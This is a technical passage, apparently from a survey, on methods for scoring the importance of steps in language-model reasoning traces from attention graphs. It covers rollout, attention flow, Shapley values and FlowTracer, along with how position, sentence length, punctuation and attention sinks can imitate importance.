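A graph across layers treats the text of the trace as fixed input. For the question "What is 15% of 80?", a rollout from the answer may give a high score to the 12 in the computation, but it doesn't capture the fact that the model wrote this 12 because of the plan. The plan's score includes only information that reaches the answer through the model's internal vectors, so rollout is closer to a direct effect than to a total effect. In a sentence graph, the edge from the computation to the plan also includes attention that helped the model decide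 what to write in the computation.

However, pooling the layers creates paths that no information can take within one pass. Suppose the computation attends to the plan only in layer 40, and the answer attends to the computation only in layer 10. The vectors the answer receives at layer 10 can't contain anything the computation took from the plan at layer 40, but the pooled graph still shows a strong path from the plan to the answer. Along this path, the plan can affect the answer only by changing which words the model writes in the computation.

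### Attention as capacity

Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's other method, treats each weight as the maximum flow its edge can carry. Every node between the start and the end must pass on exactly what it receives. A token's score is the largest flow that can travel between it and the position under study. A single path can carry only as much as its smallest weight, so the path from the question through the plan and the computation to the answer can carry 0.5, whereas the product of its weights is 0.35.

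Finding maximum flows across layers takes a lot of computation. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the complexity of rollout as $O(dn^2)$ and that of attention flow as $O(d^2n^4)$. For 48 layers and a trace of 4,208 tokens, $dn^2$ is about 850 million and $d^2n^4$ is about $7 \times 10^{17}$. Pooling makes the computation practical, since $n^4$ is only about 430 million for 144 sentences in a single layer.

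*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to models with causal attention, such as GPT-2. The extension divides each token's flow by a factor that depends on the token's position, chosen so that all tokens would score the same if all attention weights were equal. When GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is" with "doctor", the flow shifted heavily towards "profession". But the first token still contributed the most flow, whatever the input.

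### Maximum flow on the toy trace

The maximum flow from the question to the answer is 1.0 in the toy trace, as it is in any sentence graph whose rows sum to 1 and in which only the question has no earlier node to attend to. Its size therefore carries no information about the trace. The flow can't exceed 1 because the answer's attention weights sum to 1. A bottleneck can't hold it below 1 either. However one splits the nodes into a group with the question and a group with the answer, the edges between the groups have a total capacity of at least 1, because the earliest node in the answer's group attends only to nodes in the question's group, with weights that sum to 1.

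The amount of flow each step carries could distinguish the steps, but this amount can differ between maximum flows. For example, the check must deliver 0.3 to the answer. It can draw all or none of this through the aside, because the question, the plan and the computation can supply the same amount. The middle column of the table gives the range for each step across all maximum flows.

| Step | Share of a maximum flow from question to answer | Largest flow from this step to the answer |
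|---|---|---|
| S1 (plan) | .3 to .9 | .9 |
| S2 (computation) | .5 to .8 | .8 |
| S3 (aside) | 0 to .3 | .3 |
| S4 (check) | .3 | .3 |

One valid solution sends 0.9 through the plan and 0.5 through the computation, and another sends 0.3 and 0.5. The highest-ranked step therefore depends on which solution the algorithm finds.

The last column avoids this problem by calculating the maximum flow from each step to the answer separately. These values are unique, and Metzger and colleagues likewise calculate a separate flow for each token. However, the aside now ties with the check, even though the check makes little use of the aside's content. The aside's only route to the answer runs through the check, and the edge between them has enough capacity to carry all the flow the check can pass on.

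### Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, tried to give attention flow a firmer basis in game theory. The Shapley value is a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. It takes every order in which the players could join, records how much each player adds on joining, and averages the results. With $v(P)$ for the payoff that a group $P$ can earn and $P_R$ for the players who come before player $i$ in the order $R$,

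$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_R \big[ v(P_R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_R) \big]$$

Two players who always add the same amount get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything gets zero. The shares also sum to the whole payoff.

These properties are useful when steps duplicate each other, as the computation and the check may do in the toy trace. If either step alone is enough, removing one at a time gives both a score of zero, whereas their Shapley values are positive and equal.

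Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values unless every player receives the same attention, and say that a similar proof applies to rollout. They claim that in attention flow, each token's outflow is its Shapley value if the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. They acknowledge that this payoff reflects the model's confidence, not whether its prediction is correct.

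The proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger and colleagues give a counterexample in which a third token attends to two tokens with weight 0.5 each but receives only 0.5 attention. Either of the two tokens can carry a flow of 0.5 alone, but together they also carry only 0.5. Each has a Shapley value of 0.25, whereas a maximum flow may send 0.5 through one and nothing through the other.

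Even a repaired proof for tokens in one layer wouldn't cover sentences in a trace, which feed into one another. An analyst can calculate the Shapley values for the toy trace directly by finding the maximum flow for each of the 16 groups of steps and subtracting the 0.1 that flows straight from the question to the answer. The computation step gets 0.400, the plan and the check get 0.233 each, and the aside gets 0.033. The aside scores low because it adds flow only when the check is present and the plan is missing. With 144 sentences there are $2^{144}$ groups, so the analyst would have to sample them.

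### Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, object that maximum flows, unlike Shapley values, are not unique. They calculated the same maximum flow with the edges pointing forwards and then backwards, and got different token scores for every sentence they tried.

Their remedy is to add a penalty that grows without limit as the flow on any edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity. Only one flow then best balances the total against the penalty, and its total is close to the maximum when the penalty is small. In the toy trace, the aside would get some value strictly between 0 and 0.3. Having a single solution makes the scores reproducible, but the exact value depends on the form of the penalty and gives no further information about the model.

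Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. But they define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' outflows in the single flow they calculated, and any fixed set of scores is a set of Shapley values when a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of the result is trivial for the same reason.

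The choice of edge weights matters more in practice. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tried three capacities: the attention weight averaged over heads, the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and the product of the two. They set negative values to zero. They tested these on BERT text classifiers by masking the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of tokens and measuring how far the predicted label's probability fell. Averaged over five datasets, it fell by 0.30 for rollout, 0.34 for raw attention, 0.36 for flow using attention weights, 0.42 for flow using gradients and 0.44 for flow using the product.

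Tracing attention over several hops gained little in these experiments, and rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. Most of the improvement came from using gradients. The experiments also tested classifiers without causal attention and scored input tokens, so the results don't show how well flow would rank the steps of a reasoning trace.

### Flow directed at the answer

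In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) developed FlowTracer, a method for reasoning traces. It sends flow forwards from the question and keeps only the part that can reach the answer. Raw attention is unsuitable for this because each reader's weights sum to 1, but the total weight a source receives is not fixed. In the toy trace, the plan would send out 1.3 times what it takes in, and the check only 0.3 times. Much of the flow would also end in text that the answer never uses.

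FlowTracer begins by measuring how strongly each node is connected to the answer. With $W_{ki}$ for the attention that reader $k$ gives to source $i$, this reachability is 1 for the answer, and for every other node it is

$$h(i) = \sum_{k > i} W_{ki}\, h(k)$$

The calculation runs backwards from the answer. In the toy trace, the check has a reachability of 0.3, which is its weight from the answer. The aside has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The computation gets 0.5 directly from the answer, 0.2 × 0.3 through the check and 0.2 × 0.15 through the aside, for a total of 0.59. The plan has 0.618, and the question has 1.

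The method then reweights every edge by the reachability of its reader relative to that of its source:

$$W'_{ki} = W_{ki}\, \frac{h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Probability theorists know a similar operation as Doob's h-transform, which describes how a random process behaves if it is certain to reach a given target. The new weights conserve flow, since adding them up over all readers of $i$ gives

$$\sum_{k > i} W'_{ki} = \frac{1}{h(i)} \sum_{k > i} W_{ki}\, h(k) = \frac{h(i)}{h(i)} = 1$$

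The plan now sends 0.668 of its flow to the computation, 0.162 to the answer, 0.097 to the check and 0.073 to the aside. The check sends all of its flow to the answer.

Finally, FlowTracer releases one unit of flow at the question and follows it forwards. The share that arrives at node $k$ is

$$f(k) = \sum_{i < k} f(i)\, W'_{ki}$$

This share is the node's throughput. Dong and colleagues add a node's inflow and outflow, which doubles the score of every node between the question and the answer without changing their ranking.

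| Step | Throughput | Throughput if attention were even |
|---|---|---|
| S1 (plan) | .618 | .500 |
| S2 (computation) | .590 | .333 |
| S3 (aside) | .150 | .250 |
| S4 (check) | .300 | .200 |

Throughput ranks the check above the aside, which neither in-degree nor ordinary PageRank did. Unlike PageRank's scores, its scores also differ clearly from those that evenly spread attention would give. But throughput still favours early steps, as the last column shows. In a long trace with evenly spread attention, the tenth node would score about seven times as high as the seventy-second.

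### The same numbers from a random walk

In the toy trace, as in any sentence graph with a single question node and rows that sum to 1, each step's throughput equals its reachability. A walker who starts at the answer and moves back along the attention weights always ends at the question, and $h(k)$ is the probability that the walker passes through $k$ on the way. FlowTracer therefore gives the ranking that personalised PageRank approaches as the damping factor approaches 1, and the reweighting does not change it.

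*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) computes the same quantity differently. It builds a graph of generated tokens or sentences, with an adjacency matrix $A$ whose rows sum to 1, and adds up paths of every length using $A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$. The sum is finite because the graph has no cycles. For the toy trace, this gives the answer a total dependence of 0.618 on the plan and 0.590 on the computation.

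Walker and Ewetz's edge weights can come from any method that scores how earlier text influences a prediction, not just from attention. Including indirect paths made the explanations more faithful than using only the prompt's direct influence, with average gains of up to 40%. This supports following several hops, but they scored parts of the prompt, not the steps between the prompt and the answer.

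The equivalence does not hold in the graphs that Dong and colleagues use. Their nodes are tokens, each token attends partly to itself, and the flow starts in equal amounts from every question token. In these graphs, the reweighting changes the ranking because it makes a question token with weak links to the answer pass on as much flow as one with strong links.

### Masking high-flow tokens

To test throughput, Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer 500 randomly chosen GSM8K questions. They cut each response at a random point, selected 20% of the tokens before the cut, and stopped all later tokens from attending to the selected ones. They then had the model write the rest of the response again.

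| Tokens masked | Final answer changed | Switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest throughput | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest throughput | 14.9% | 0.5% |

If each condition covers all 500 responses, the gap of 16.4 percentage points between high-throughput and random tokens is over five standard errors. Throughput clearly distinguishes the tokens that the model depends on to continue.

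It is less clear how much of the change was due to masking, because the experiment had no control in which the model rewrote the rest with nothing masked. The model sampled its text at random, so some answers would have changed anyway. The two columns are also hard to reconcile. An answer that changes without switching between right and wrong must have been wrong both times, and this happened in 31% of cases for the high-throughput tokens, which is a lot for grade-school problems. This may be partly because Dong and colleagues counted a response as wrong if they couldn't extract an answer from it.

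The published examples look more like general damage than a changed decision. In one question, a reader has finished 36 pages of a 120-page book and wants to read half of the rest tomorrow. With high-throughput tokens masked, the model lost track of results it had already calculated, wrote that 120 pages were left, and gave 120 as the answer instead of 42. With low-throughput tokens masked, it took a slightly different route and still reached 42.

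Masking a fifth of the text also can't show which step was pivotal. The tokens with the highest throughput are often punctuation, line breaks and repeated symbols, and masking many of these at once may disrupt the model regardless of where they are in the text. Masking the same number of randomly chosen punctuation marks would test this. Masking the tokens that receive the most attention would show whether following attention over several hops helped. Dong and colleagues made neither comparison.

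### Training with throughput

FlowTracer is mainly intended for training. As Li and colleagues did with future attention influence, Dong and colleagues multiply the credit by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest throughput, using attention from the middle third of the layers. Their baseline is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that credits all tokens equally. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 base models with responses of up to 1,024 tokens (1K) or 8,192 tokens (8K).

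| Tokens with extra credit | 4B, 1K | 4B, 8K | 8B, 1K | 8B, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| High attention | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| High throughput | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

Throughput gave the best results in all four settings. It also did best on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, scoring 63.2% against 60.4% for high attention and 52.6% for GRPO. The extra computation lengthens a training step by 2.1% to 4.5%.

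The lead over plain attention may be smaller than it appears in the table. The attention baseline follows a paper by Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Dong and colleagues'. In that paper, the best version reached 43.2% with Qwen3-8B-Base. Both papers report 39.4% for GRPO and 39.6% for random tokens, which suggests that they used the same setup. If so, throughput beats the best earlier attention score by 0.2 percentage points rather than 2.1.

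The gains also depend on how the method uses the scores. With the 4B model and short responses, multiplying the credit by 2 instead of 1.5 lowered accuracy to 33.3%, below plain GRPO. Using throughput itself as the weight lowered it to 28.7%, because a few tokens have enormous values. Dong and colleagues conclude that throughput is better for ranking tokens than for measuring how much each one matters. A token with ten times the throughput of another therefore isn't necessarily ten times as important.

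As with future attention influence, a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the selected tokens determined any single answer. Throughput also traces the paths that lead to the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. When a response fails, GRPO therefore discourages high-throughput tokens more strongly, even if many of them belong to correct steps that came before a mistake. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based only on the outcome isn't always enough to separate correct steps from mistaken ones.

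Most of the gain came from delimiters such as punctuation and line breaks. Dong and colleagues split the tokens into delimiters and content words, and gave extra credit only to the 40% with the highest throughput within one group. With the 4B model and short responses, the full method raised accuracy from 37.1% to 39.4%. Crediting only delimiters raised it to 38.8%, about three quarters of that improvement, and crediting only content words raised it to 37.6%. The experiment did not include a control that credited randomly chosen delimiters, so it is unclear whether a delimiter's throughput matters or whether crediting any delimiters would work as well.

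### From tokens to sentences

FlowTracer scores tokens, but adding up their scores doesn't give the throughput of a sentence. If one unit of flow enters a sentence and passes through ten of its tokens in turn, the sum counts it ten times, so long sentences with strong internal attention would score too high. Averaging would give too low a score to a sentence that passes all of its flow through a single full stop.

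An analyst can avoid both problems by pooling the attention into a sentence graph before calculating the flow, as in the toy trace. Another option is to keep the token graph, delete all of a sentence's tokens at once, and calculate the share of the flow that can no longer reach the answer. Dong and colleagues do neither, and don't compare throughput with the effect of resampling a sentence.

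## How position, length and punctuation imitate importance

A sentence can score highly on an attention graph for reasons unrelated to its content. In the toy trace, early steps had the highest throughput even when every sentence spread its attention evenly. Scores computed with even attention give a baseline for traces of any length, because they are the scores sentences would get if attention carried no information.

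### Scores under even attention

Suppose that each sentence divides its attention equally among all earlier ones, so that sentence $i$ gives $1/(i-1)$ to each. The total attention that sentence $j$ of $n$ receives is then

$$D_j = \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} \frac{1}{i-1} = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1} = H(n-1) - H(j-1)$$

where $H(k) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}$ is the $k$-th harmonic number. In a trace of 100 sentences, sentence 10 receives 2.35 and sentence 90 receives 0.11, or 22 times less. Sentence 10 has more readers, and its first readers have few other sentences to attend to. Dividing by the number of readers corrects only for the first of these advantages, and still leaves sentence 10 with a mean of 0.026 against 0.011.

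*Attention as a Compass* (2025) scores each step by summing the attention it receives from all later steps. It reports that most high-scoring steps involve planning or verification. Since a trace often starts with a plan, position could explain some of the high scores for planning. Position is less likely to explain the high scores for verification, which tends to come later.

Flow scores have a similar slope. A walker that starts at the last sentence and always moves to a randomly chosen earlier one has a $1/j$ chance of ever visiting sentence $j$, which is 0.1 for sentence 10 and 0.011 for sentence 90. This is because the walker is equally likely to land on any of the first $j$ sentences when it reaches them, and if it lands before sentence $j$, it can't go back to $j$.

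In a sentence graph with a single question node, this chance is also the sentence's throughput. Dong and colleagues argue that conserving flow removes the bias caused by the graph's shape, but it doesn't remove this advantage of early sentences. PageRank also gives early sentences this advantage, though its restarts reduce it slightly.

### Dilution and recency

Real attention is uneven, and Bogdan and colleagues describe two opposing effects of position on their receiver-head scores. The first is dilution. If two sentences attract all the attention at sentence 20, each can get half of it, but by sentence 100 there may be ten such sentences with a tenth each. Late sentences receive attention only from sentences that split it many ways, whereas early ones also receive it from other early sentences, which split it among fewer.

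The second effect is recency. Sentences attend more to what came shortly before them, and only nearby sentences can attend to a late one. In a trace of 120 sentences numbered from 0, the last sentence comes 19 sentences after sentence 100 and 99 after sentence 20. Recency therefore raises the average score of late sentences. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

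Both effects stem from how the models work. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* shows that common ways of encoding position make attention weaken with distance within a layer. Across layers, attention drifts towards the first token. In the paper's experiments, the weakening only partly offset this drift, and deeper models favoured the start of the text more. A score that follows attention through many layers may therefore favour early sentences even when a single-layer score favours late ones.

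Bogdan and colleagues' main correction is to ignore attention between sentences fewer than four apart. The table shows how much this helps in a trace of 100 sentences under two simple attention patterns that don't depend on the sentences' content. In the first, attention is spread evenly. In the second, it is inversely proportional to distance, so a sentence ten places back gets a tenth of the weight of the one just before.

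| Pattern | Readers counted | Mean received by sentence 10 | Mean received by sentence 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | All | .026 | .011 |
| Even | At least four sentences later | .024 | .010 |
| Falling with distance | All | .016 | .057 |
| Falling with distance | At least four sentences later | .010 | .030 |

The gap removes the strongest local attention, which halves the score of sentence 90 in the second pattern, but it barely changes the comparison between early and late sentences. Sentence 10 still scores over twice as high as sentence 90 under even attention, and sentence 90 still scores about three times as high as sentence 10 when attention falls with distance. Different heads can therefore have opposite position biases.

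The gap also counts sentences, whereas attention depends on distance in tokens. In the trace about 66666, sentences 44 to 47 total only 25 words, so sentence 48 is still close to sentence 43. Four long calculations would separate two sentences by much more. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the gap doesn't fully correct for recency. They say exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidates their findings, and they made no further adjustment.

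### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little to the result. The first token of a text is usually one. A sink has a small value vector, so a head can give it spare attention with little effect on the head's output. Whoever builds the graph can exclude the first few tokens, but this misses the sinks that some models have in the middle of a trace.

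*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found such secondary sinks in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in Bogdan and colleagues' study. In one example, the sinks were tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. These tokens looked ordinary until layer 22, where the part of the layer that processes each token separately gave them very long vectors pointing in almost the same direction as the first token's. Their key and value vectors became smaller than those of ordinary tokens.

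The process starts before layer 22. By layer 19, the vectors of future sinks formed a separate cluster, and replacing them with an average vector in earlier layers often prevented the sink. But this explanation may not hold for other models, and a correction that works for one model may fail for another. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks have no universal mechanism, because models can lack any one of the components it identifies and still have sinks.

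Attention received can't distinguish a sink from an important step. Wong and colleagues measure a sink's strength as the average attention it gets from later tokens, and other researchers use the same column mean to find important sentences.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sinks of this kind are rare. Wong and colleagues counted 75 in 30 traces on AIME problems, and 214 in a second set of 500 traces. They would distort the scores of only a few sentences per trace, but a single sink could raise a head's kurtosis enough for it to be mistaken for a receiver head when heads are chosen.

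Secondary sinks can't fully explain receiver heads, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has no secondary sinks but still has heads that concentrate on a few sentences. They might explain why receiver heads are more common in late layers in the Qwen model but not in the Llama model. Comparing the positions of the sinks with those of the highest-scoring sentences would test this.

Sinks are a bigger problem in some other models. On the same 30 traces, Wong and colleagues found 134 secondary sinks in Qwen3-8B, 7,662 in Qwen3-14B and 33,727 in Qwen3-32B. The last figure is more than 1,100 per trace.

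### Why punctuation gathers attention

Secondary sinks tend to be tokens with little meaning of their own. In Qwen3-14B, about a fifth of them were line breaks and another third were the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9. Wong and colleagues count these digits as uninformative too, but that is less obvious in a mathematics trace, where a single digit can be the result of a calculation.

Punctuation may also gather attention because it carries information. A full stop comes at the end of its sentence, so its vector can combine the sentence's content into a summary that later tokens can use. Dong and colleagues interpret high-throughput delimiters in this way. *SyncThink* (2026) makes a similar argument about the marker that ends the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. It calls the marker a "reasoning attention sink", but suggests that it compresses the preceding reasoning into a form the model can answer from. In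 other models, words such as "Therefore" may do the same.

Attention to a full stop should count towards its sentence's score if the full stop summarises the sentence, but counting it would inflate the score if the full stop is a sink that contributes almost nothing. A sink's value vector is unusually short, which helps to distinguish the two cases. The graph's builder also has to decide where the end-of-reasoning marker belongs, because attaching it to the last sentence could make that sentence seem important to the answer.

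### Sentence length

Sum pooling favours long sentences, and mean pooling fully corrects for this only if attention is spread evenly within each sentence. Punctuation can reverse the bias, so that mean pooling favours short sentences. Suppose the full stop of each sentence receives an attention weight of 0.01 and every other token receives 0.0002. Sum pooling gives a sentence of 40 tokens 0.0178 and one of 5 tokens 0.0108. Mean pooling gives them 0.0004 and 0.0022, so the short sentence scores about five times as high.

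Sentence length might affect Bogdan and colleagues' comparison between kinds of sentences, which uses mean pooling. Self-checks and expressions of uncertainty tend to score highly, and many of those in the trace about 66666 are short, such as "Let me check that." Calculations tend to score low, and they can contain many tokens because Qwen models split numbers into single digits. Some of the difference in scores could therefore come from length. Comparing sentences with similar numbers of tokens would show whether it does.

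### Subtracting a positional baseline

The simplest correction is to subtract the score a sentence would get from its position alone. The table does this for the toy trace, using even attention as the baseline.

| Step | Total received | Baseline | Difference | Throughput | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (plan) | 1.30 | 1.28 | .02 | .618 | .500 | .118 |
| S2 (computation) | .90 | .78 | .12 | .590 | .333 | .257 |
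| S3 (aside) | .50 | .45 | .05 | .150 | .250 | −.100 |
| S4 (check) | .30 | .20 | .10 | .300 | .200 | .100 |

Total attention received depends almost entirely on position, and the plan drops from first to last after the correction. Throughput retains more information, as the computation and the plan still rank highest and only the aside falls below its baseline.

Uniform attention is too crude a baseline for real traces because it ignores recency. A better baseline would be the attention each head usually gives at each distance and position, estimated from other traces and subtracted from the observed attention. The same method could estimate how much attention a head usually gives to line breaks or digits.

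Shuffled text is another baseline. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares how models attend to their real reasoning and to a shuffled version. The difference was 7 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 across five tasks, but only 0 to 6 for Qwen3-0.6B, whose attention the paper describes as purely positional. Qwen3-0.6B still needed its reasoning on 55% of GSM8K problems, so positional attention is not evidence that the text is unnecessary. For a sentence graph, one could shuffle the sentences and check whether high scores follow the sentences or stay at the same positions.

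### Controlling for position in a correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities agree after removing what each shares with a third. With $s$ for the graph score, $e$ for the causal effect and $p$ for position, it is

$$r_{se \cdot p} = \frac{r_{se} - r_{sp}\, r_{ep}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sp}^2)(1 - r_{ep}^2)}}$$

This correction could greatly change Bogdan and colleagues' correlation of .22 between receiver-head scores and resampling effects. If scores and effects each had a correlation of −.47 with position, the partial correlation would be zero. If both correlations with position were −.3, it would be .14. But if one were .3 and the other −.3, position would be hiding part of the relationship, and the partial correlation would be .34.

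Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrected for position in *Beyond the Opening*, a study of how the first token of a trace, such as "Okay" or "First", affects the trace's length in three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They swapped the first token, kept the text after it fixed, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed at each later position. Positions with larger changes also gave the first token more attention, with average rank correlations of .32 to .40. After they removed linear trends with position, the correlations were still .25 to .38.

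Position thus explained only a small part of the relationship, although a linear correction may not fully remove the effect of dilution, which is nonlinear. The result is encouraging for attention as a signal, but it comes from comparing many readers of one token. Ranking sentences requires comparing many sources, which also differ in length and punctuation.

A graph score should also predict causal effects better than sentence order or its reverse alone. Position may predict them poorly in some settings. *Reasoning Models Know What’s Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* found that the importance it decoded from a model's internal states correlated little with a step's position, length or category. However, that study first cut each trace at the point where the model had enough text to answer correctly, which removed many of the redundant late steps.

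The same study shows why a random baseline is useful. It removed steps one by one, as long as the model could still reach the correct answer. For GPT-OSS-20B on a set of hard mathematics problems, 31.7% of the steps remained when another language model chose the order of removal, and 26.2% remained when the order was random. The random version had more steps to try, but without it, the language model's ranking would have looked much more informative.

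Correcting for position or length can also remove a real effect. An early plan may matter more because it comes early, when it can still shape most of the trace. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, raise the same problem about adjusting for response length. If reasoning makes the response longer, the adjustment removes some of the signal. Results are therefore worth reporting both with and without the correction.

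### Matched controls

In an intervention, the best control for a high-scoring step is a low-scoring one with a similar position, length and mix of tokens. Masking or deleting random steps isn't enough, because if the high-scoring steps are longer or contain more line breaks, changing them may do more damage regardless of their content.

A study by Li and colleagues of when models settle on an answer shows how the choice of control can matter. They looked at steps that barely changed the internal probability of the correct answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut the trace at such a step than when they cut it at a random step. But these steps often come after the model has settled on its answer, so the random cut probably removed more useful reasoning. In a second test, they replaced the text of single steps and used a neighbour at most two steps away as one control.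 Replacing the neighbour did more harm, which is better evidence that the low-change steps matter less, because the positions were almost the same.

Liu and colleagues used a different control. They compared blocking attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions with blocking it at every third position. Blocking at the sensitive positions did more to reduce the difference in length between traces that began with "First" and those that began with "Okay", even though it affected fewer positions. The amount of blocking therefore can't explain the result, but position still could, because the sensitive positions were more common early in the trace and the control positions were evenly spaced.

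Singh and colleagues come closest to a fully matched test, though they score steps with gradients instead of attention. In each trace, they selected the two steps with the highest estimated influence on the answer and a control step at a similar position. They set the internal vectors of each step to zero at one layer and had the model continue. They describe length as only a weak tie-break in choosing the control, but in their formula a 20-token difference in length counts as much as a difference in position of a fifth of the trace, so the steps may be better matched on length than they suggest.

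Removing the high-scoring steps did no more harm than removing the controls. Accuracy was the same in 86% of 488 comparisons. In the other 70, removing the high-scoring steps did more harm in 33 cases and less in 37. The test was not very sensitive, since it used a single layer and recorded only whether the answer was correct. It also didn't match steps by function, so it could compare a calculation with a summary. Singh and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary and draw no conclusion about which steps matter.

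## Why an attention weight is not a measure of influence

Correcting an attention graph for position, length and punctuation does not make its edges a measure of influence. An attention weight gives a source's share in an average, but what the source adds also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies. Whether that addition changes the output depends on the other heads, the residual stream and the later layers.

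### From weight to contribution

After a head has averaged the value vectors, it multiplies the result by a matrix called the output projection, which converts it into the coordinates of the residual stream. Both steps are linear, so the head's output for token $i$ is a sum with one term per source:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the output projection. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measures a source's contribution by the length of its term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. By this measure, a source with a small weight can contribute more than one with a large weight. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a vector of length 20 with a weight of 0.1 contributes 2.0,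 twice as much as a vector of length 1 with a weight of 1.

Value vectors can explain how the check in the toy trace gives half of its attention to the aside without using it. In this simplified example, each sentence is one token and vectors have two coordinates. The first coordinate raises the score of "12" as the next word, and the second does not affect that score. The weights below are the check's attention weights, and the vectors are invented.

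| Source | Weight | $f(x)$ | Weight × $f(x)$ | Length | Effect on "12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (question) | 0.1 | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| S1 (plan) | 0.2 | (−1.5, 2) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | −0.3 |
| S2 (computation) | 0.2 | (6, 2.5) | (1.2, 0.5) | 1.30 | 1.2 |
| S3 (aside) | 0.5 | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0 |

The aside has the largest attention weight but contributes the least, one thirteenth as much as the computation. The plan and the computation have equal weights, but the plan makes "12" less likely while the computation makes it more likely.

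Heads can also cancel each other. Suppose a second head gives the computation a weight of 0.6 and turns it into the vector (−2, 0). This head subtracts 1.2 from the first coordinate, exactly what the first head added. The average weight on the computation across the two heads is 0.4, double the first head's 0.2, but the computation's combined effect on "12" through them is zero.

The layer then adds the heads' output to the residual stream, where a contribution of 1.2 has little effect if the reader's own vector is much longer. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Because this network isn't linear, a large change in one direction may barely affect its output, while a small change in another may affect it strongly. Later layers can amplify or erase the result.

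In BERT, the differences in length are modest for most words and large for a few. Kobayashi and colleagues ran it on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the length of $f(x)$ typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times a head's average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the separator token, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributed little to the output of the heads that attended to it most. The correlation was −0.25 for full stops and commas and only −0.06 for other tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but the attention weights didn't reflect this difference.

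### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated what attention weights explain long before reasoning models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models that classified texts or answered questions about them. Most used an LSTM, a recurrent network, to read the text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and the model based its prediction on the average.

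First, they compared the attention weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and with the change in the output when they left the word out. For film reviews, attention's average Kendall rank correlation was .37 with gradients and about .30 with leaving words out. For sorting newsgroup posts, the correlation was as low as .05. The other two measures of a word's importance generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

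The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about .65 for film reviews when a simpler network processed each word on its own. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the mismatch because each of its vectors can contain information from the whole text. A weight on the vector at "waste" can then also apply to information from other words. Transformers have the same problem in every layer after the first.

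Their other experiments changed the weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Such alternatives were common, though not for records of patients with diabetes, where a few informative words probably determined the prediction.

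Wiegreffe and Pinter replied six months later in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same result. They also argued that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one.

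Their first experiment trained models in which every word had the same attention weight. On one news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was .964 with learned weights and .960 with equal ones. Learned attention contributed almost nothing on that dataset, so changing it could hardly affect the prediction. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from .775 to .706. They also trained eight models from different random starting points and found that attention on some texts varied widely even without adversarial training.

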